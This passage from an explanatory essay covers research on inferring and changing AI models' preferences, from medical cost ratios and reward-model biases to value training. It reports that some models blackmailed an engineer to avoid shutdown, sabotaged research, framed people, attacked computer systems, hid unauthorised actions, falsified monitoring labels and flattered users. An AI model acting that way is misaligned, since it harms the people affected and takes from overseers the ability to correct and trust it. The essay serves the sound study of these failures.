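where c_FP is the cost of a false positive (diagnosing a healthy patient) and c_FN is the cost of a false negative (missing a sick one). If the model can't defer, diagnosing is the cheaper action when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

When a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the model should diagnose any patient whose chance of disease is above 20%. If it can also defer, and deferring is half as bad as a false alarm, it should defer whenever that chance is between 12.5% and 50%.

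The same formula lets an observer infer costs from choices. When a model can't defer and diagnoses disease in a patient who has a 30% chance of it, the model must treat a missed case as at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If it rules the disease out at 15%, the ratio is at most 5.7. Real choices are noisier, so Yamin and colleagues used a three-option formula related to Bradley-Terry, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(−expected cost). They then looked for the costs that made the model's decisions most probable.

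The researchers also asked each model what the costs should be, first for the condition in general and then for a specific patient. The table shows how often the model's decision was the lowest-cost one under each set of costs. For the last column, the researchers showed the model its own probability estimate before it decided, and fitted new costs to those decisions.

| Model | Costs it gave in general | Costs it gave for the patient | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, own estimate shown |
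|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

When GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, the costs it stated predicted its decisions worse than picking one of the three actions at random. The models usually stated a higher ratio of missed-case cost to false-alarm cost than their decisions implied. For Llama, however, costs fitted to its decisions predicted them hardly better than the costs it stated for each patient.

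The comparison is somewhat biased against the models' own answers. The researchers asked the models what the costs "should be", so the models may have described an ideal rather than their own behaviour. The researchers also appear to have tested the fitted costs on the same decisions used to fit them. In some conditions the models almost always deferred, so any low enough cost of deferral would match nearly all their decisions, and those decisions reveal little about how the models compare the two kinds of error.

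Errors in the probability estimates matter less. Adding random noise that shifted the estimates by about 10% on average changed the typical fitted ratio by at most 2.5%. Showing the models their own estimates had a much larger effect. It made them more decisive, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty, although it gave them no new information about the patient. The fitted ratios therefore describe how a model decides with a particular prompt, and a hospital that changed the prompt would have to refit them.

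### Telling a model which costs to use

Yamin and colleagues next put a set of costs in the prompt, told the models to consider them, and fitted new costs to the resulting decisions. They measured progress towards the requested ratio on a logarithmic scale:

progress = 1 − log(new ratio / requested ratio) / log(old ratio / requested ratio)

Suppose a model's decisions imply that a missed case is 16 times as bad as a false alarm, and the prompt specifies a ratio of 4. If the model's decisions under that prompt imply a ratio of 8, progress is 0.5. A ratio of 4 gives 1, 2 gives 1.5, and 32 gives −0.5 because the model has moved the wrong way.

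Most ratios moved in the right direction, but many undershot or overshot the target. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target (between 0.8 and 1.2), though its ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's ratios moved the wrong way in 25% of settings and tended to undershoot. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek the most likely to move the wrong way.

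A hospital would also want to know in advance how much such an instruction will help. To predict this, the researchers kept each model's probability estimates, replaced its old costs with the requested ones, and calculated how much less harm its decisions would do by the requested standard. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56. When the researchers used the costs each model actually adopted instead of the requested ones, the correlation rose to 0.91.

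The second figure shows that most of the forecasting error came from models adopting costs other than the ones in the prompt, and little came from behaviour that a set of costs could not describe. It is not itself a forecast, because the adopted costs can't be known until the model has made its new decisions.

The benefit of correcting a model's beliefs was harder to predict than the benefit of correcting its costs. The researchers gave the models accurate probabilities and predicted the benefit assuming the models' costs would stay the same. These predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefit. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the calculation accounted for the new costs implied by the models' decisions. So an instruction meant to change only what a model believes can also change what it appears to prefer.

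### Training a model to vote like an assembly

An instruction affects a model only while it is in the prompt, whereas training changes the model itself. Mazeika and colleagues used training to try to replace a model's whole set of preferences with those of a citizen assembly, a group of randomly selected citizens who debate an issue and try to reach a consensus.

They simulated the assembly with Llama 3.3 70B. For each question about which of two outcomes is better, the model answered as six different Americans. Their age, occupation, income and other details came from census data, and the researchers assigned each one to the Democrats or the Republicans at random. They then trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B to match the votes. If p is the share of the six who chose A, the penalty for each question is

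loss = −p ln P(A) − (1 − p) ln P(B)

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the small model gives to each answer. If four of the six chose A, the loss is lowest, at 0.64, when the model also gives A a probability of two-thirds. It is 0.69 if the model is undecided and 1.03 if it gives A a probability of 95%. The method therefore teaches the model how divided the assembly is as well as which side won. A second penalty kept the network's internal activity on ordinary text close to what it had been before.

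Training raised the small model's rate of agreement with the assembly's majority on test questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its political preferences also became visibly less biased, which Mazeika and colleagues regard as evidence that the training generalised.

The new test questions reused outcomes from the training questions. The researchers drew all 12,746 questions from the same 373 outcomes and used 80% of the questions for training, so each outcome came up in about 55 training questions on average. A model could do well on the test by learning a score for each outcome, without learning anything that would help it score a new one. To test whether a model can score new outcomes, the researchers would have to keep some outcomes out of training.

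One result goes beyond the trained format. After training, the model named its top-scoring option in 30.0% of its answers to open-ended questions, down from 36.6% before training. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that the model still uses its utilities after training has rewritten them. But the old and new rankings probably share many favourites, since the model already agreed with the assembly on nearly three-quarters of questions, so some of the 30% could come from the old ranking. Testing questions on which the two rankings have different favourites would show which ranking the open-ended answers follow.

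Even complete success would have given the model the preferences of simulated Americans, who voted without debating. Real citizens might vote differently, or might change their minds after hearing one another.

### Teaching reward models to mark down jargon

Other researchers have tried to correct the weight a model gives to a single feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models and people disagreed about jargon, vagueness and other surface features, and looked for a cause in the models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. For list formatting, the figure was 65.5%. A reward model could have learned from this data that both features are signs of a good answer.

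To correct this, the researchers added comparisons that teach the opposite preference. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it, and trained the reward model to score the chosen answer above the rewritten one.

Suppose a reward model gives the chosen answer a score of 1.0 and the rejected one 0.5, and jargon adds 0.8 to any score. If the rejected answer is rewritten with jargon, it scores 1.3 and wrongly outscores the chosen one, for a loss of 0.85. If the model stopped rewarding jargon, the loss would fall to 0.47. The new comparisons therefore have the most influence where a feature such as jargon lifts a worse answer above a better one.

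Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

Those two increases occurred because the new comparisons always penalised the feature, although people liked lists about as much as the reward models already favoured them, and liked sycophantic answers slightly more. Training against a feature makes a model more human-like only if the model gave that feature more weight than people do. Whether the sycophancy result is a fault depends on the developer's goal, since a developer who wants honest advice may prefer a reward model that gives flattery less weight than people do.

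This is good evidence that developers can change a feature weight. However, GPT-4o produced both the training rewrites and the test pairs, so the reward models may have learned to recognise the way GPT-4o writes jargon. Testing them on jargon-heavy answers written by people would help to rule that out. Developers would also need to train a chatbot with the corrected reward model to see whether the chatbot writes more plainly.

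### Side effects of teaching a value

Changing one preference may change others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) sorted existing comparisons of answers by the values they expressed, then trained eight open models on each of 15 values in turn. If the rejected answer was the one that expressed the value, they reversed the comparison. They also tried telling the models to express the value.

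In models that had already been post-trained, the instruction had a much larger effect than the training. The chat version of OLMo 2 expressed the target value in 2.7% of its answers before either, 3.9% after training alone, 53.8% with the instruction alone and 56.4% with both. Base models hardly responded to the instruction alone and responded more to training.

Models also expressed values related to the ones they were taught, such as fairness after being taught justice, and innovation after being taught creativity. Each of the 15 values made the models more validating towards users. Values such as honesty and empathy made them refuse more harmful requests, while creativity made them refuse fewer, with a larger effect than deception or violence. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics barely moved, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these effects.

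The changes in validation and refusals were seen in models that had received both the training and the instruction, so the instruction may account for much of them. Expressing a value in an essay is also weaker evidence of a preference than making a choice because of that value. Still, the results suggest that developers who change one preference should measure the others again.

### Good conduct and the reasons for it

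In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to change how Anthropic's Claude models behave in difficult situations. Earlier tests had put models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The new experiments used three such tests, in which the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time.

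The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. Then they tried a version in which the AI also reasoned about its ethical obligations. They generated those examples by giving a model instructions about honesty or respect for rules, then removed the instructions before training. In a third approach, the user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice.

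| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but training on advice improved the results of a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of misconduct, while training on the similar dilemmas did not. Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

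One explanation is that values are hard to infer from choices alone, because many rules can fit the same choice. If an example shows an AI declining to blackmail someone, a model could learn rules such as "don't harm people" or "don't use private emails in a story about a shutdown". Fewer rules fit an answer that also explains why blackmail is wrong.

The advice format alone was not enough. In the last step of preparing those examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The quality of the reasoning therefore seems to have mattered more than how different the training examples were from the test.

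Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Training on both reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, even though none of the text was written about the situations in the tests. The researchers think that a model without enough relevant safety training falls back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do, and much science fiction suggests that an AI would resort to blackmail. Consistent with this explanation, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

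The effect of the name is also a reason for caution, because it suggests that some of the character's good conduct doesn't carry over to every role the model can play. After the document training, models still gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. They had partly learned facts about a character called Claude, which a model can know without acting on them.

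### How far the changes carry

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

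The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found poor generalisation when they trained on test-like dilemmas, and the methods that generalised well were the best of many they tried. They worked mainly with two older models and do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. Lindsey makes a general judgement based on newer models and a wider range of training, and does not say that every method fails. Models still misbehave. In July 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers.

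Later training could also undo a change. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents survived a further round of reinforcement learning, but that round was also meant to make the model less harmful. Long training on something unrelated, such as coding, would be a harder test. In August 2026, Anthropic had AI agents develop remedies for ten alignment failures, but it did not test whether the gains would survive extensive training of that kind.

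### An experiment to tell a new preference from new answers

If a preference is a disposition to choose, then a model that changes its answers on even one test has a new preference, though perhaps a very narrow one. To change a preference in a useful sense, training must also change the model's choices in situations it did not cover. None of these experiments directly measures how far a single changed preference generalizes.

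In tests of twenty models, Wang and colleagues found an aversion to questions whose honest answers are unwelcome. Researchers could compare two ways of reducing it. They would train one copy of a model on pairs of questions, rewarding it for choosing between them without regard to how welcome the answers would be. They would train a second copy on conversations that explain why people are entitled to unwelcome truths, but that include no choices between questions. A third copy would train on unrelated text as a control.

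Before training, the researchers would fit a score U_old to each question from the model's choices. They would also calculate U_target, the score the question would have without the aversion. After training, they would estimate a number w separately in each new situation:

U = w × U_target + (1 − w) × U_old

A w of 0 means that the model still has its old preference in that situation, and a w of 1 means that it has fully adopted the new one. The estimate requires pairs of questions that the two sets of scores rank differently, because on other pairs both predict the same choice. These invented results show what the two possibilities would look like:

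| Situation | w if only the test answers changed | w if the preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs in the trained format | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Subjects absent from the training | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| An agent choosing which customer to answer first | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| The same agent, playing a different character | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The agent's choices would need to have real consequences, with nothing in the prompt to suggest a test. Researchers could not rely on the model's written reasoning to check its motives, since Lindsey reports that the newest models do more of their thinking without writing it down. They could instead use a probe inside the network, like the one Gilg and colleagues used on Gemma, to check whether the probe's reading for questions with unwelcome answers had changed along with the choices.

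Finally, they would train all three copies on several weeks of coding tasks and measure w again. If w fell only in the copy that learned from choices, developers would have good reason to teach explanations. If it fell in both, they would need to repeat the training after every later stage or leave it until last.
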